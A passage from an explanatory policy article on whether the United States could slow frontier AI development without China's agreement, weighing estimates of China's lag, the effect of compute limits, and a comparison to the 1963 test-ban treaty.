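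The American government's absence therefore mattered most. It can make rules that bind every developer in the country and protect them from antitrust claims, so it alone could bring about most of the agreement that the companies say they want. In his November remarks, reported by VOA, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

### Could China undo an American slowdown?

Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them. In this view, any long slowdown needs either Chinese agreement or a larger lead.

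ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They benefit from distillation, proven methods, and buying similar training material more cheaply. If American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

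Limits on American compute would reduce the lead more. If compute and efficiency both triple each year, a developer that gives up half its compute loses ln 2 / ln 9 years, or just under four months. American companies would still be about three months ahead. The calculation leaves out the slower progress in algorithms that would result from running fewer experiments.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. The argument is stronger for a delay of a few months than for a long one. Chinese researchers can also learn from leaks, theft and conversations with American colleagues, and postponing a release would not stop any of these. If the United States made no progress for two years, Chinese companies would also have time to make their own discoveries.

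A larger lead may not make Washington more willing to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people there how far ahead of China the US would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined implied that a bigger lead is always better. She argues that fear of losing influences the decision more than measurements do, because many people still describe China as catching up even though its models have consistently tested months behind American ones.

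In 1963 the superpowers could accept a treaty without France and China because they had tens of thousands of warheads and neither country could threaten their lead for decades. Chinese AI developers are already within months of the American ones. A short American slowdown could probably work without them, but a long one would need China's cooperation, unless Chinese progress depends on American progress even more than ChinaTalk estimates.
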